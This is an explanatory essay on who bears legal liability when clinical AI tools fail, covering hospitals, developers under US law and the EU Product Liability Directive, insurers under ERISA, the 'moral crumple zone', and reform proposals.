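A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, a rule called vicarious liability. Many physicians at American hospitals are not employees, which makes it harder to hold the hospital responsible for their decisions. But a hospital can also be negligent itself. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the highest court in Illinois upheld a verdict against a hospital after a young man lost his leg. The jury could have found that the nurses did not check the circulation in his leg often enough, or that the hospital should have required a consultation.

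The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that buys a tool without testing it or fails to notice when it stops working. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, told Physicians Practice that health systems face liability if they do not properly vet, oversee and implement AI tools.

The lactate fault described earlier shows how difficult such a claim could be. A relabeled laboratory result caused a sepsis tool to miss 20 patients in April instead of the usual 10. The nurses and physicians may have acted reasonably, so the patients' best claim would be against the hospital for failing to monitor the tool. But the tool would have missed about half of those 20 anyway. On the monthly figures alone, each patient has a 50% chance of having been affected by the fault, and proof requires more than 50%. The hospital could determine which patients were affected by recalculating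 each score with the correct lactate value, if it had kept the data. An affected patient would still have to prove that an alert would have led to treatment in time.

Hospitals can also affect their physicians' liability through their guidelines. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of physicians' views on a drug recommendation tool, one physician says that hospital guidelines protect a doctor from liability. Another, who had testified in a malpractice case, compares the tool to a colleague and says that following its advice against a professional society's guidelines would be as risky as following another physician's. The comparison is one physician's reading of the law, and mock jurors seem to give a tool's advice some weight even when it departs from standard care.

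### Developers and the learned intermediary

An injured patient can also sue the company that made the tool. Product liability law can require a manufacturer to pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a failure to warn of risks. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but Simon expects many suits over AI devices, particularly those that reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which usually requires no clinical data.

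The learned intermediary doctrine gives developers a strong defense. According to Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, the manufacturer of a medical device can typically meet its duty to warn by informing the physician, who must interpret the information for the patient. The doctrine makes sense for a drug whose side effects a physician can look up. It fits prediction tools less well, because the hospital chooses the tool, a committee may be the only group to see the validation data, and the physician receives an alert.

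Contracts shift more of the risk to clinicians. In Shryock (2026), *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*, the health lawyer Dan Silverboard says many vendors broadly disclaim liability and require a physician to sign off on the output. He thinks a vendor could still be liable if its program were wholly deficient, for example because it was trained on false data. A disclaimer in a contract with a hospital would not normally stop an injured patient, who never signed it, from suing the vendor.

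Developers will face stricter rules under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Patients must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts may presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

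The EU's Product Liability Directive makes developers liable for harm caused by a defective product, meaning one less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong prediction does not by itself make a tool defective. A sepsis tool whose developer discloses that it misses one case in five may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect. A patient would have a stronger claim if the tool performed much worse than the developer had stated, or if an update had made it less accurate. The directive leaves claims against hospitals and physicians to national law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI.

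### Insurers

Insurers often face less liability for a wrongful denial than hospitals face for a mistake in treatment. Under ERISA, a patient with employer coverage who wins in court can generally recover the benefit the plan should have paid, and sometimes legal fees, but no compensation for the injury the denial caused. If a plan wrongly refused to cover a $12,000 stay in a nursing facility, and the patient went home, fell and never walked again, the plan would owe about $12,000.

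This gives plans little financial reason to prevent wrongful denials. If a plan wrongly refused 100 such stays and 20 patients won their challenges, it would pay $240,000 instead of $1.2 million. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) calls the remedies "notoriously limited" and notes that ERISA also displaces many state laws that might offer more.

Medicare Advantage members have a similar problem, since the nH Predict plaintiffs may pursue only claims for breach of contract. The fifth premise is therefore weakest in insurance, where a named physician may have signed the denial, possibly without anyone having to compensate the patient for the harm that followed.

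### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied Duke's sepsis tool, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organizations behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, lost control and received much of the blame.

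Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe how a clinic could buy an accurate decision support system, tell its physicians to check the outputs instead of doing full assessments, and give them more patients because checking is faster. The physicians would soon have no time to do more than agree. When an output was wrong, the record would show that a physician approved it, although the clinic had designed the work in a way that made a proper check impossible.

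Physicians expect to be blamed when they trust a tool's output and a patient is harmed. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* quotes a psychiatrist who imagines trusting a machine's assessment of a patient who then dies by suicide, and who concludes, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault."

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, 199 mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organization that deployed the system and the system itself. A third assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, these jurors often moved that share not only to the organization but also to the user and even the victim.

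The reply to Elish is that patients need a named, responsible person. Without one, the hospital can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the hospital's data, and the patient may never get an explanation. Personal responsibility can also make a reviewer more careful, and a physician can consider a patient's wishes in a way that a distant company cannot. Berz similarly argues that a clinician must remain ready to justify each decision in terms others can understand.

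This is a good argument for requiring someone to explain the decision, but that person need not also pay for every failure. A hospital could name a physician to answer the patient's questions and still accept liability for errors caused by its own staffing or software. Malpractice insurance covers much of the financial cost to physicians, but they still face professional consequences, because American insurers must report payments made on behalf of a named practitioner to a federal database that hospitals check before granting privileges.

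In principle, negligence law already protects a reviewer who could not reasonably have caught the error, because it judges conduct in light of the circumstances. But jurors who know how the case ended may overestimate how visible the error was. Evidence of how many alerts the reviewer had to handle, and how often other clinicians missed the same kind of error, would help correct this.

### Proposals to move liability

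The AMA wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and prevent harm. It says a hospital or insurer should be liable if it requires physicians to use a tool and this prevents them from reducing the risk. It also says developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their systems' failures and carry insurance. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in this result, but the principle is sound because it gives the parties who can fix a problem a reason to do so. It is harder to apply when several parties could have prevented the harm, as with the lactate fault, which the laboratory, the hospital and the vendor could each have caught.

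*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes treating the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit, with hospital protocols that shield clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. A protocol cannot stop a patient from suing, but a hospital could promise to defend the clinician and pay any damages, which would reduce the pressure to act on every alert. The promise should cover careful overrides that turn out to be wrong, since a clinician who correctly overrides a flawed output seldom needs protection.

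Another option is to divide the damages according to each party's contribution. Berz discusses this proportionate liability as a possible response when no one can trace the harm to a single party. It would avoid placing the whole cost on the physician who signed, but experts would have to argue over percentages, and a patient could lose part of the award if one of the companies went bankrupt.

Berz also suggests no-fault compensation in limited areas. A fund would pay patients injured by certain tools without requiring proof of negligence, which would help families who cannot prove causation by the usual test. Someone would still have to decide which deaths the tool had contributed to. Flat contributions would give hospitals little reason to monitor their tools, so the fund would need to charge more to hospitals with worse records.

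Monahan reviews a proposal by law professor Jennifer Oliva to regulate companies that sell coverage algorithms to insurers. States would require vendors to validate their software before sale and monitor it afterwards, and patients could sue vendors that broke the rules. Oliva argues that because these duties would apply to a product and not to a benefit plan, ERISA might not displace them. She accepts that courts could disagree, in which case the law would still cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and plans that employers buy from insurers, but not self-funded employer plans.
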